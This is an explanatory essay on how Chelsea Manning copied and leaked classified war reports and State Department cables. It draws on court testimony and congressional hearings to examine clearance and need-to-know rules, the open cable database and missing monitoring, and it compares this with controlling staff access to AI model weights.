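# Broad access on classified networks, the Chelsea Manning disclosures, and access to AI model weights

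## Clearances, need-to-know and what was taken

Between November 2009 and May 2010, Chelsea Manning, a junior US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq then known as Bradley Manning, copied more than 700,000 war reports, diplomatic cables and other files and passed them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. It was the largest leak in US military history at the time. Manning had a clearance and a workstation, and nearly everything she took was open to her and many other people, because the government had chosen to share such material widely after the attacks of September 2001. Security specialists call someone like Manning an insider, meaning a person who misuses access that their employer properly gave them.

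Companies that build advanced AI now hold secret model weights, the files of numbers that make up an AI model, which many of their staff need for their work. They face a decision similar to the one the Pentagon and the State Department faced earlier about how many people to give access to and on what terms.

### Levels and clearances

*Executive Order 13526*, issued by President Barack Obama in 2009, sets three levels of classification according to the harm disclosure could do. An official marks information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and must choose the lower of two levels if there is significant doubt between them. The order took effect in late June 2010, after Manning's arrest.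 When she copied the files, *Executive Order 12958* was in force, with the same three levels.

A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is trustworthy enough to be eligible for information classified up to a given level. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, describes how investigators look into the applicant, adjudicators decide whether the applicant is eligible, and checks continue afterwards. Under reforms now in progress, one tier of investigation covers Confidential and Secret, and a higher tier covers Top Secret.

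A clearance means that an agency has found a person eligible for access to classified information, but it doesn't entitle them to see any particular file. Under Obama's order, they must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the information. Many eligible people don't have access. For fiscal year 2019, ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021) gives official totals of 4.2 million people eligible for access and 2.9 million "in access".

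### Need-to-know and compartmentation

Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a clearance may see a secret only if their work requires it. The 2009 order defines need-to-know as a determination that someone requires access to *specific* classified information to carry out a lawful government function. An analyst who studies militias east of Baghdad needs reports of roadside bombs in that area, but it is much harder to see why the same analyst needs a cable about Iceland. BBC News' *Siprnet*, an explainer from the week the cables came out, reported that analysts were raising this objection.

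Under a federal rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody has a right to classified information by rank or position alone. Whoever holds the information decides who may see it, so a sergeant in charge of a safe can properly turn away a colonel. This works less well with a searchable database, where the owner of a document decides once, when posting it, and nobody checks each reader afterward, even if there are half a million of them. A separate rule in the eCFR requires agency heads to identify the missions and personnel that need access, which allows an agency to settle need-to-know for a whole group at once. The need-to-know test can therefore become a formality while the rule remains in force.

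The order also requires agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions. An official can therefore break the rules by withholding too much as well as by sharing too much.

Compartmentation is a stricter arrangement that divides secrets into parts so that each person can reach only their own. In the order, its main form is the special access program, which adds safeguards beyond those normal for a given level. Only the heads of a few departments, the Director of National Intelligence and their principal deputies can ordinarily create one, and only when a statute requires it or when they find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and the normal criteria will not protect it. The number of people with access has to be reasonably small. Agency heads must review each program every year and keep the number of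 programs to an absolute minimum. Compartmentation is therefore the exception, presumably because restricting who can see information also limits how many people can use it.

### SIPRNet and JWICS

Most of what Manning took came from SIPRNet, the US military's worldwide network for information classified up to Secret. Two senior Pentagon officials, Teresa Takai and Thomas Ferguson, described it to a Senate committee in their *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011). The Defense Department built SIPRNet in the mid-1990s as a kind of classified internet, with physically protected connections and encryption that isolates it from other networks. Each military organisation runs its own local network and chooses what to share with the others. Most of the material is on searchable web pages, and one search covers every connected agency whose systems give the user access. By 2011 the network linked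 about 2,000 Defense Department locations and had 400,000 to 500,000 users from the department, all of whom needed a Secret clearance.

According to a users' guide that BBC News summarised, SIPRNet terminals had to be in secure locations, users had to be approved and registered, and any storage device plugged into a terminal became classified as Secret.

JWICS is the separate US network for Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. People reach it from terminals in secure rooms. Manning was cleared for Top Secret and compartmented material, and she could use both networks from her workstation at Forward Operating Base Hammer, near Baghdad.

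Press reports in 2010 often put the number of SIPRNet users far above the Pentagon's figure. BBC News reported about 2.5 million. Scientific American's *WikiLeaks Breach Highlights Insider Security Threat* cited an estimate of more than 3 million from a 1993 government audit, but SIPRNet did not yet exist in 1993, and the audit was counting people with clearances. Scientific American noted that nobody knew how many of them had jobs that would give them access to the network.

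The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2011) contains the first precise official count of people with security clearances, for October 2010. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, gives the total as 4,266,091, of whom about 1.4 million held a Top Secret clearance. The federation also cites an earlier official estimate of 2.4 million, which left out some intelligence staff. The BBC's figure is close to that estimate and may be based on it, but the BBC names no source.

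The Pentagon's number is the better estimate of how many people could log in. It is consistent with the department's plan, described in the same testimony, to issue 500,000 smart cards to SIPRNet users, and with the NZ Herald's figure of 500,000 to 600,000. It leaves out users at the State Department and other agencies, so the true total was somewhat higher.

Half a million is still a very large number of people to trust. Suppose vetting were so good that only one user in 100,000 would ever leak. Among 450,000 users, the expected number of leakers would still be four or five, and the chance of at least one would be about 99 percent. The rate is invented, but even at one in a million the chance is more than a third. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *WikiLeaks*, discussing the cables, makes the general point that a secret is only as safe as the least trusted person who knows it.

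### What Manning passed on

At a court hearing in February 2013, Manning took responsibility for sending WikiLeaks the cables, the helicopter video and other records, as Aftergood (2013) reported in *Bradley Manning Takes Responsibility*. Two of the main collections consisted of "significant activity" reports, or SigActs, which are short records of single events such as a bomb attack or a firefight. They came from CIDNE, the military's system for field reports, which had a separate database for each war. The cables were written reports between US embassies and Washington. The Guantanamo files were assessments of individual prisoners at the US detention camp in Cuba. The video showed a US helicopter crew killing a group of people, including two journalists, in Baghdad in July 2007.

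| Material | Number of items | Classification | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baghdad helicopter video | 1 | Unclassified | April 2010 |
| Afghanistan SigActs | About 91,000 | Up to Secret | July 2010, with some held back |
| Iraq SigActs | 391,832 | Up to Secret | October 2010 |
| State Department cables | 251,287 | More than 15,000 Secret, about 100,000 Confidential, the rest unclassified | November 2010 to September 2011 |
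| Guantanamo detainee files | More than 700 | Secret | April 2011 |

WikiLeaks also published a few smaller items in 2010, including one cable from Reykjavik in February and an internal Army report on the threat WikiLeaks posed, which MyJoyOnline mentions in its tally of about 725,000 files.

Nothing in the table was Top Secret. BBC News reported that about 6 percent of the cables were Secret, 40 percent were Confidential, and the rest were unclassified. The government was prepared to let hundreds of thousands of people read most of these documents individually, but it was unusual for one person to take them all. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the items do not reveal separately. But that rule covers how to mark a collection, and does not by itself stop a user who may open any one document from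 opening a quarter of a million.

### Model weights

An AI language model is a very long list of numbers. Training begins with numbers that are close to random. A program feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Computing the weights can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying them costs almost nothing. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

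Most people who use a leading company's best model don't have access to its weights. They send text to the company's computers and receive an answer, so the company can keep logs, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. None of these controls work on someone who has a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them. That person can also train the model further, and a fairly small amount of extra training can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. They can make more copies too, and deleting the original would not affect any of them.

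WikiLeaks also lost control of the cables. It had planned to release them in stages, with vulnerable people's names removed. But an encrypted file containing the full set was already circulating online, and a journalist published the passphrase in a book, believing it had expired. By September 2011 anyone could read all the cables, and no one, including WikiLeaks, could take the file back.

A stolen cable gives its reader information, while stolen weights let a thief run the model and use whatever abilities it has. That can make a theft of weights more harmful, but weights are also harder to steal in a useful form. A thief who took a tenth of the cables would still have 25,000 of them, whereas a tenth of a model's weights includes very little that runs. Stealing a model therefore generally means moving nearly all of a very large file.

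AI researchers want to work with weights because a model's answers show what it does but not why. White-box access, meaning access to a model's weights or internal activity, lets them examine the computation behind an answer. They can also retrain a model to test whether its safe behaviour survives, or switch off part of it and see what changes. Engineers need to load the weights to make the model run faster or on new chips. Much of this work is trial and error, and researchers will make fewer attempts if each one requires a two-day wait for permission.

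The government and the labs both have secrets that many people need for their work. Both therefore have to work out which parts of that access they can narrow with little downside.

Narrowing access by subject, as need-to-know requires, often makes people's work harder. Schneier thinks it impossible to know beforehand what information people will need to do their jobs. Takai and Ferguson told the senators that better controls could keep a financial analyst out of bulk intelligence data, but conceded that a general intelligence analyst would still need enormous amounts of it. An organization can also limit how many items a person opens in a day, require a colleague's agreement, monitor use, and prevent copies from leaving the building. An analyst in Iraq may well have needed to search a quarter of a million cables, but it is hard to think of a task that required her to carry them out of the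 room on a disc. Similarly, a researcher who retrains a model needs its weights loaded on the company's machines, but may not need a file that she can move.

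## How diplomatic cables came to be open to half a million soldiers

The State Department put its cables on SIPRNet because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies asked it to. They asked because inquiries into the September 2001 attacks had found that agencies kept facts from one another that together might have exposed the plot.

### The case for sharing

The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reported in 2004 that the biggest obstacle to good analysis was resistance to sharing information. Sometimes information was available to other agencies, but none of them asked for it. For example, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had undistributed information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, in January 2000. In other cases, an agency distributed information only through a compartmented channel,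 or could not share it when another agency asked.

The commissioners blamed the need-to-know rule. To apply it, somebody has to know in advance who will need a piece of information, but an investigator may not discover the need until after reading it. They also thought the rule rested on a Cold War judgement that the risk of disclosure outweighed the benefits of wider sharing. Officials had reason to apply it strictly, because they could be prosecuted or disciplined for sharing too much but faced no penalty for sharing too little. The commissioners wanted to replace the rule with a "need-to-share" culture.

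Under their proposal, controls would apply to particular data, so getting onto the network would not be enough to read everything on it. An agency would separate the facts in each report from the sources and methods behind them, and circulate the facts widely. A reader could ask for more detail, and the network would grant or refuse the request under set rules and record who had asked.

Congress took up much of this in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. One section, which OpenJurist's *6 U.S.C. § 485* reproduces with later amendments, directed the president to create an "information sharing environment" for terrorism information. As far as practicable, the environment had to include audits, access controls and authentication of each user's identity. The section also called for agency heads to reduce overclassification and unnecessary requirements for the originating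 agency's approval.

Sharing documents was much easier than controlling who could read them. An agency can put its existing documents on a web server within months. To control access document by document, it needs reliable labels on the documents and an up-to-date record of each reader's job.

The Pentagon had already started to widen access to its data in May 2003, when its chief information officer, John Stenbit, set out a new policy in the *DoD Net-Centric Data Strategy Memorandum*. A December 2004 directive ordered the department to carry it out. In briefing slides on the policy, the Department of Defense called for offices to post all data to shared spaces "except when limited by security, policy, or regulations". Offices also had to attach descriptive tags so that people could find the data by searching. Until then, engineers had mostly built connections between particular systems for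 a known purpose. The new policy was meant to serve "unanticipated users", people whose needs the office posting the data had not foreseen.

According to Nextgov's *DOD blazes trail for net-centric strategy* (2003), officials had decided to post intelligence quickly and let analysts in the field choose what they wanted. Previously, other analysts had processed it first. Stenbit defended the idea in Congress by imagining himself as a soldier in Afghanistan who had to go over a hill the next morning.

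This is hard to reconcile with need-to-know. An office cannot judge whether a reader's work requires a document if it doesn't know who the reader will be. The security exception allowed an office to withhold data, but the office then had to justify departing from normal practice. Senior officials kept pushing for wider sharing for years. In March 2007 John Grimes, by then the Pentagon's chief information officer, was still complaining that information was "hidden and hoarded", as Nextgov's *Grimes* (2007) reported.

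### Net-Centric Diplomacy

Net-Centric Diplomacy, the searchable database of State Department cables on SIPRNet, came out of this policy. Patrick Kennedy, the department's under secretary for management, told the Senate's homeland security committee in March 2011 that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had told State they needed its reporting on SIPRNet and had paid for the work. Thomas Ferguson of the Pentagon confirmed at the same hearing, published as *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), that the request came from his department and the Director of National Intelligence.

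Warrick (2010), in *WikiLeaks cable dump reveals flaws of State Department's information-sharing tool*, dated the funding agreement to 2005 and the launch to 2006. Charlie Wisecarver, State's former chief technology officer, testified at Manning's court-martial in June 2013 that the project had begun earlier, in 2003, under a Pentagon programme called Horizontal Fusion and became Net-Centric Diplomacy three years later, Courthouse News reported. A private contractor, Creative Information Technology, developed the system. The number of embassies on SIPRNet rose from 125 in 2002 to 180 in 2005, according to The Guardian's *Siprnet: where America stores its secret cables* (2010).

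The drafter of a cable chose its captions, which determined where it went. If the drafter added SIPDIS, a computer sent a copy to the database. According to the Guardian, an internal State Department guide reserved SIPDIS for reporting and other informational messages suitable for release to other agencies. More sensitive cables had other captions, such as NODIS (no distribution), EXDIS (executive distribution) and ROGER (intelligence). Wisecarver testified that certain restrictive markings kept cables off the database.

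The selection therefore depended on thousands of drafters choosing carefully each time, and many apparently didn't. An anonymous State Department official told Warrick that embassy staff added SIPDIS by rote, often without fully understanding what it meant. As an example, the official asked whether a soldier needed to see embarrassing remarks about the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. The published cables support this account, since they include a great deal of diplomatic gossip with no obvious military use.

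The captions may also have kept useful cables out of the database. Wisecarver listed TERREP, the caption for terrorism-related matters, among the more sensitive ones. If State held those cables back too, soldiers would have missed some of the reporting most relevant to the database's original purpose.

SIPRNet users faced no further checks when they opened Net-Centric Diplomacy. According to HuffPost, Wisecarver testified that State had put no authorisation or authentication measures in place. Fuller, who covered the trial for a group supporting Manning, reported in *Content, access, and value of the State Department cables* (2013) that Wisecarver also said nothing prevented users from downloading cables. According to O'Brien's *Transcript* (2012) of an earlier hearing, Marguerite Coffey, the former head of State's review team, was also not aware of any password on the database.

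The U.S. Army's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013) records evidence from Gerald Mundy, who had managed State's firewalls, in terms that both sides accepted. The database sat in a zone between SIPRNet and State's own classified network, with a firewall on each side. The firewalls checked the address of the connecting computer, not the identity of the person using it. What a user could then open was controlled by the database, "if at all". Manning, like every SIPRNet user, was authorised to connect.

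State had thus taken some care to keep outsiders off its internal network, but it left the cables where half a million outsiders could read them all. Warrick reported that the database was a finalist for a government excellence award in 2006, and that John Negroponte, then Director of National Intelligence, presented it as an example to other agencies in January 2007.

### Two departments, each relying on the other

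Senator Susan Collins asked at the hearing how a private in Iraq could read cables about countries unrelated to the job. Kennedy replied that when State provides information to another agency, that agency "takes on the responsibility of controlling access by their people". Wisecarver agreed under cross-examination that State had relied on the military to guard against abuse.

The military had a different rule. Ferguson told the Senate committee that the owner of each SIPRNet site decides who may open it. Many owners protected their sites with passwords, and the rest were open to anyone on the network.

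Under the Pentagon's rule, the owner of Net-Centric Diplomacy decided who could read the cables, but it was unclear who the owner was. Kennedy described the cables as going onto a Defense Department database. Mundy called it "our NCD database", and State's staff ran the firewall in front of it. When the leak became public in November 2010, State cut off access from SIPRNet. On balance, the evidence indicates that State owned the database, so it could have restricted readers but believed this was someone else's job. The Pentagon, which was paying for the system and supplying most of its potential readers, could have noticed that it had no controls.

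The Pentagon vetted its users and guarded its terminals, but neither measure limited which cables a cleared person could open. Ferguson said commanders in the war zones wanted troops to be able to reach any SIPRNet database and move information quickly, and he admitted that "we took a risk". The users had passed background investigations, and the department focused mostly on outside intruders.

### Kennedy's reason, and how well it holds up

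Kennedy argued that it would be "a grave mistake" for the State Department to decide, across some 65 agencies, that Private Smith should get one cable and Lieutenant Jones another. The department doesn't know what Private Smith's work involves, so it might easily withhold a cable that Private Smith needed.

This seems right as an argument against picking readers by name, and it is also the commission's argument against need-to-know. In an October 2005 order, which OpenJurist reprints with the statute, President George W. Bush told agencies to give terrorism information to the heads of other counterterrorism agencies, and left those agencies to distribute it internally. Takai and Ferguson of the Pentagon warned that even their own department would find it difficult to categorise its many roles and decide what each should see. They also told the senators that passwords were a poor solution,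 because administering thousands of them takes a lot of labour.

But Kennedy's argument fits State's older way of sharing cables much better than it fits the database. Kennedy (2011), in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy*, explained that agencies gave State profiles of what they needed, and State's system automatically sent them matching cables. Each agency then passed the cables on to its own staff. Net-Centric Diplomacy let readers go straight to the cables. This removed the step at which a receiving agency might have exercised its responsibility, though State still assumed that someone was performing that step.

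The older route also carried far more cables. Kennedy told the senators that State had posted some 250,000 cables to the database, and in the same period had sent 2.4 million to the 65 agencies through other systems. Some cables may be counted in both figures, since State could send a cable both ways. HuffPost reported that the database was growing by 300,000 cables a year in the mid-2000s, which can't be true of the part on SIPRNet if Kennedy's total is correct. HuffPost's figure may refer to State's whole archive, for which diplomats' spouses at one point scanned old cables, some from the Second World War.

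Kennedy cited the figures to show that State was still sharing cables after it closed the SIPRNet route. They also show that most distribution of cables never depended on opening a database to everyone. Net-Centric Diplomacy added search. Susan Swart, State's former chief information officer, testified that users could look for any cable they needed without waiting for someone to send it (Fuller, 2013, *Govt. wants to blame Manning for harm yet to come from WikiLeaks*). A former State Department official told The Washington Times (2010) that an embassy could see what other embassies had reported even if it wasn't on the original distribution list. For a reader with an unexpected question, that could be more useful than receiving thousands of cables automatically.

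State could have let people search for cables without giving every user the full text. Kennedy's written statement raised the possibility of a database that would show only details such as the subject line. A cleared person who found a relevant cable would request it through their own agency, so State would not need to know anything about the individual user. This is close to what the commission had proposed in 2004. Having to request cables would have slowed people down, which matters to a soldier planning a raid that night, and subject lines can themselves reveal sensitive information. But someone who copied the whole index would have obtained a quarter of a million subject lines without the text of the cables.

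Limiting how much someone can copy requires even less knowledge of the reader. Paul Wormeli, who ran an industry group that promoted information sharing, told The Washington Times that mass copying should be one of the most tightly restricted kinds of access. Collins compared the problem to that of a credit card company, which spots unusual charges almost at once. State already had some of the necessary data. Mundy's firewall software logged the source address, date and time of every connection, and his staff checked the logs daily, but only for troubleshooting. According to Warrick, the system had no features to detect someone downloading huge numbers of cables. An alarm on the number of requests from one computer would have given someone a reason to find out who was using it, though the alarm itself could not have identified the person.

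So Kennedy had a good reason not to choose readers one by one, but it didn't justify letting each of them take everything.

### What sharing had achieved

After the leak, both senators who led the committee argued against a return to the habits of the 1990s. Joseph Lieberman, its chairman, credited information sharing with the success of special forces and intelligence agencies against al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Taliban. He said the Americans could sometimes act within an hour on what they learned in a raid. He also cited a Saudi student who was building bombs in Texas. The FBI found the student after a chemical supplier reported suspicious purchases. Collins cited Najibullah Zazi, whom the authorities had stopped from bombing the New York subway.

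These are real benefits, but the senators did not connect any of them to the cable database. The Texas case started with a tip from a company. The raids, the strongest example, depended on quick sharing of information between units working on the same enemy, which does not require giving every analyst access to every embassy's reporting. The Senate committee heard no example of anyone uncovering a plot or attack by searching Net-Centric Diplomacy. Such examples may exist, perhaps classified, but Warrick found that few diplomats had even heard of the database.

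Collins put more weight on two failures from late 2009. On Christmas Day, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit. According to Collins, an American embassy in Africa had received credible information about him, but it did not reach the National Counterterrorism Center in time, so he was not on the No Fly List. The month before, Major Nidal Hasan had killed 13 people at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas. An FBI-led task force had known that Hasan was in contact with a terrorism suspect but had not told the Army.

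In both cases, as Collins described them, someone with a specific warning failed to get it to the office that needed it. A large searchable archive helps only if it contains the warning and someone thinks to look. Her examples are a good reason to send warnings promptly, but a weaker reason to grant the kind of access Manning had.

The pressure to share nonetheless continued. In March 2010, Patrick F. Kennedy told a House committee about the president's orders to fix "systemic failures" after the airliner attack (*Statement of Patrick F. Kennedy*, 2010). In May, the month of Manning's arrest, Director of National Intelligence Dennis Blair asked the State Department to add its officials' emails to Net-Centric Diplomacy. Warrick reported that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton refused.

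### The audit requirement of 2007

Collins was particularly frustrated because Congress had already acted. She told the hearing that a homeland security law she and Lieberman wrote in 2007 had required military and intelligence agencies to install audit capabilities, with robust access controls, on classified systems. Those capabilities could have included alerts about suspicious downloads.

The text is narrower than her description. The general call for audits and access controls dates from the 2004 act. The 2007 law added "continuous, real-time, and immutable audit capabilities, to the maximum extent practicable". Immutable here means that nobody can alter the record afterwards. Both provisions apply to the information sharing environment, which covers terrorism and related threats. Many of the cables had nothing to do with terrorism, and an agency could always argue that a control was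 not practicable. In the 2007 law, Congress also asked the president to report on whether agencies could stop using markings that restrict sharing, so it was still pressing for more sharing while it asked for better records.

The danger was known before the leak. The commission had called for audit trails in 2004, and Congress had called for them in legislation twice before Manning reached Iraq. Ferguson told the senators that the Pentagon began installing security software on its computers in 2008. By the time of the leak, it was on about 40 percent of systems in the continental United States. It was not available in the war zones, where units had improvised their networks from different equipment and each system would have needed separate work.

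## How the files were copied, November 2009 to May 2010

Manning described the copying in a long statement that she wrote in confinement and read aloud at a pretrial hearing at Fort Meade, Maryland, on 28 February 2013. O'Brien transcribed it. Manning was pleading guilty to some charges and contesting others, so she had reason to present her conduct favourably. But Army investigators had already searched her computers and collected network logs, and their evidence agrees with her account on most dates and methods.

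### The war reports

Manning belonged to a small team at Forward Operating Base Hammer that studied Shia militias. The team worked twelve-hour shifts in a secure room, on laptops connected to SIPRNet. She worked from SigActs, which she plotted on maps and counted to find trends, and she had unlimited access to CIDNE's databases for both Iraq and Afghanistan.

The laptops were unreliable. Allen Milliman, the contractor who repaired them, testified that at least one needed attention every day, and that heat and dust were the most common cause of failure, according to courtroom notes that O'Brien published. The laptop Manning shared with another analyst seemed to need the most attention. The network connection was slow and sometimes failed. At Fort Drum, her home base in New York, Manning had learned to back up her work, and in Iraq she kept copies on paper, on her laptops, on the brigade's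 shared drive and on rewritable discs.

At first Manning saved only the SigActs from her own area. In late December 2009 she decided it would be easier to save all of them. CIDNE let her export a month of reports at a time into a spreadsheet, which she did in the background while working on other things. Exporting the reports took about a week for each war. After compression, nearly half a million reports fitted on one disc. She said she labelled it with its classification and left it in the open so that anyone in the section could use it when the network was down.

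The rules clearly allowed Manning to read these reports and export them for analysis. It is less clear that they allowed the disc. Captain Casey Fulton, an intelligence officer in the section, testified that soldiers could burn discs only to share information with Iraqi forces. Fulton also knew of no work reason to copy the whole Afghanistan database, although the brigade had expected to go to Afghanistan before the Army changed its orders. But if Manning kept the disc on open display, her colleagues seem to have accepted such backups or not to have cared. She also broke the rule that only administrators could install programs when she downloaded one from the internet to compress the reports and moved it to her SIPRNet laptop on a disc.

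An alarm triggered by large exports might not have helped much. The Iraq reports that WikiLeaks published cover six years, so a month's export averaged more than 5,000 reports, and an analyst looking for trends has a good reason to want that many. Role-based access, which limits what people can open according to their jobs, would have protected the Afghan reports better, because an analyst in Baghdad could have worked without them. It would not have protected the 391,832 reports from Iraq, which were the core of Manning's job.

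On 8 January 2010, at the end of her shift, Manning put the disc in the cargo pocket of her uniform and walked out. She copied it to her personal laptop in her living quarters and returned it at the start of her next shift. This clearly broke the rule against moving classified files to an unclassified computer. Because she had returned the disc, an inventory would have found none missing. A search at the door might have caught her. So might a rule requiring a second person to be present when anyone burned a disc, because that person could have asked why an analyst in Baghdad needed records of both the Iraq and Afghanistan wars.

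Manning moved the files to a camera's memory card and flew home on leave on 23 January. By her account, she offered them to a reporter at *The Washington Post*, who did not seem to take her seriously, and left a message at *The New York Times* that nobody answered. On 3 February she uploaded the files to WikiLeaks through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. She left the card at her aunt's house in Maryland.

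Investigators later recovered the card. David Shaver, an agent in the Army's computer crime unit, testified in December 2011 that it held an encrypted archive. According to the notes of that day's hearing published by O'Brien, he opened the archive with the password to Manning's laptop, which she had reused and a colleague of his had already found. Inside were two spreadsheets, one with about 91,000 reports from Afghanistan and the other with about 400,000 from Iraq. Shaver compared them line by line with what WikiLeaks had published and concluded that they appeared to be the source files.

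File dates in the archive also suggest that Manning was thinking about publication sooner than her account to the court implies. She said that she had made the copies purely as a backup. She also said that she had drafted the covering note she sent WikiLeaks with the files while preparing to give them to the *Post*, which by her account she approached only during her leave. The file containing the note dates from 9 January, the day after she took the disc out and two weeks before the leave began. Another file, with contact details for WikiLeaks, dates from 30 November. These dates don't show that the backup was a pretext. Whatever she intended, her colleagues would have seen the same labelled disc in the same conference room.

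### One cable from Reykjavik

In late December 2009 Captain Steven Lim emailed Manning's whole intelligence section a link to the State Department's cables on Net-Centric Diplomacy and told its members to read them and use them in their work. Manning said that she read virtually every cable about Iraq, then began opening others that made her curious.

Manning had also been following WikiLeaks's online chat room, where people were discussing Icesave, a dispute over who should compensate British and Dutch savers after an Icelandic bank collapsed. She searched the database for Iceland in January and found nothing about the dispute. On 14 February she tried again and found a two-page cable from the US embassy in Reykjavik. She thought it showed two larger countries bullying Iceland. The next day she burned it to a disc, took it to her quarters and uploaded it, and WikiLeaks published it within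 hours. She concluded from this that the upload page worked and that the war reports must have arrived.

Fulton testified that Manning had no work reason to research Iceland. But no control prevented her from doing so, and her superiors had encouraged analysts to read widely. According to O'Brien's transcript of the plea hearing, Manning admitted having "knowingly accessed" the cable but denied that she had "exceeded authorized access". The distinction mattered legally, and it also describes the security problem quite well, because she could open the cable by requesting it.

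A cap on downloads could not have stopped somebody from taking one document, but a review of searches might at least have prompted questions. On another government site, which required a login, investigators found that Manning had searched for "Iceland" and "WikiLeaks" about 30 times each. Sergeant Chad Madaras, who shared her computers and studied the same militias, testified that he had never searched for either and had never used the State Department's system. Comparing two analysts with the same job is a simple way to find unusual behaviour, but this comparison alone would have shown only that one of them was interested in Iceland.

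The same disc held the Baghdad helicopter video. Another analyst had found it on the shared drive, and several soldiers and officers had watched and discussed it at work. Manning sent the video to WikiLeaks on about 21 February. In early March she moved on to the Guantanamo prisoner files, for which she used a new tool.

### The whole collection

Wget is a free program that automatically fetches web pages from a list of addresses. Manning downloaded it from the internet and carried it to her SIPRNet laptop on a disc. On 7 March, she gave it a list of links to the Guantanamo files, which it fetched one after another.

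Three weeks later she did the same with the cables, running several copies of Wget in the background while she did her daily tasks. According to her statement, the download lasted from 28 March to 9 April and covered every cable in the database up to the end of February 2010. On 10 April she carried a disc to her quarters, sorted and compressed the cables on her own laptop, and sent them to WikiLeaks.

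Two sets of logs show the traffic. One came from Centaur, a military system whose sensors record which computers exchange data, when, and how much. The other came from the firewall in front of the State Department's server and counted connections. Shaver presented both in court, and the notes of the hearing give these figures for the busiest days. A dash marks a figure missing from the notes.

| Date in 2010 | Data transferred (megabytes) | Connections |
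|---|---|---|
| 28 March | 1,299 | 52,135 |
| 29 March | 2,236 | – |
| 30 March | 2,677 | – |
| 31 March | 2,217 | 77,573 |
| 1 April | 1,399 | 57,274 |
| 5 April | – | 78,738 |
| 8 April | – | 73,091 |
| 9 April | – | 95,057 |

In the first five days, Manning's computer exchanged nearly 10 gigabytes with the database. It made about 800,000 connections from early March to the end of May.

Manning took 13 days, counting the first and last, to download the 251,287 cables that WikiLeaks obtained. That is an average of about 19,300 cables a day, or one every four and a half seconds around the clock. An analyst who took three minutes to read a two-page cable and did nothing else for a twelve-hour shift would read 240 a day, and would need nearly three years to read the whole collection. Manning's average was about 80 times that rate. It was also about 13 times the 1,440 cables a day that someone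 could open by clicking on a new one every 30 seconds for the same twelve hours.

Manning copied far more than even a heavy user would, so an alarm could have been set at almost any threshold between the two. A daily cap would also have limited the copying. At 500 cables a day, twice what the tireless reader could manage, she would have collected at most 21,000 between 28 March and 8 May, when she lost her place in the secure room, or about a twelfth of what she took.

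The rules allowed Manning to open all of these cables, but not to run Wget. Captain Thomas Cherepko, who was responsible for the brigade's networks, testified that the program was unauthorised, and Milliman did not think that anyone had approved it. Manning's lawyers replied that Wget is a tool for mining data, which is what intelligence analysts do. Shaver agreed, and conceded that he did not know whether other computers in the room had Wget too. Technicians had not set up the laptops to refuse new programs, though Milliman admitted that they could have. He told soldiers to stop adding software, but he saw himself as working for them.

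On 3 May Manning used Wget again to fetch the cables from March and April, but the file became corrupted and she lost access before she could make another copy. Investigators found a damaged archive on her SIPRNet laptop that matches this description. None of the cables in it had appeared on WikiLeaks.

Other evidence connected the secure room to Manning's quarters. The software that burned discs on the SIPRNet laptops named each disc with the date and time. Mark Johnson, a contractor who examined Manning's own laptop, found the same names in its records, dated from 15 February to 4 May. He also recovered remnants of about 16,000 cables and a short program for converting cables into spreadsheet rows. Shaver found more than 100,000 deleted cables in a similar spreadsheet on the second SIPRNet laptop Manning used. Her lawyers pointed out that having cables on a classified computer was not proof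 of wrongdoing, which also helps explain why nobody noticed them at the time.

### Why nothing raised an alarm

Technicians had disabled the USB ports on the laptops, so memory sticks did not work, but any user could burn files to a disc. When a prosecutor asked Cherepko what prevented a soldier from burning classified information to a disc, he said the only safeguard was trust that soldiers would not do it.

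The Pentagon deliberately let troops in the war zones use discs because they needed to carry data quickly between networks that did not connect, including from American systems to those of allies. This was part of the risk that Thomas Ferguson admitted to at the March 2011 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. He said many agencies in the United States had blocked removable media for a decade or more.

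Units needed to work quickly, and those sharing intelligence with Iraqi forces had to move files off a classified network, but that doesn't mean every analyst needed a disc burner. Ferguson told the senators that units could work just as fast if they burned discs only at a few shared stations, with two people present. If he was right, the department had gained little by taking the risk of making burners more widely available.

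The Pentagon's new monitoring software had not reached Iraq, but it might not have caught Manning even if it had. Teresa Takai, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told the senators that the software detects whether a computer has a device that can write to removable media. Every laptop in the room had an authorised one. The component for spotting unusual behaviour by users was still in testing in March 2011, a year after Manning took the cables.

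Centaur, part of a system for detecting intrusions, was already running while Manning copied the files. Its sensors recorded the gigabytes moving from the State Department's server to a laptop in Iraq. But the Defense Department was mostly watching for break-ins, and someone doing that would have had little reason to examine traffic between two approved computers, however much of it there was. An internal Pentagon study after the leak found that the department had only a limited ability to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks and had not defined clearly enough who should deal with insiders.

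Nobody in the brigade was checking very closely either. Cherepko looked after more than 2,000 users and spent most of his time keeping the network running. Around the turn of the year, he also became the brigade's information security manager. He had never submitted the documents the Army used to certify a network as secure, and he told the court that nobody had trained him to do so. The brigade had lost the forms on which users agreed to its rules, including Manning's and his own. Soldiers kept music, films and games on the classified shared drive. Cherepko deleted the music whenever he saw it, but it kept reappearing, and he could not recall anyone being punished.

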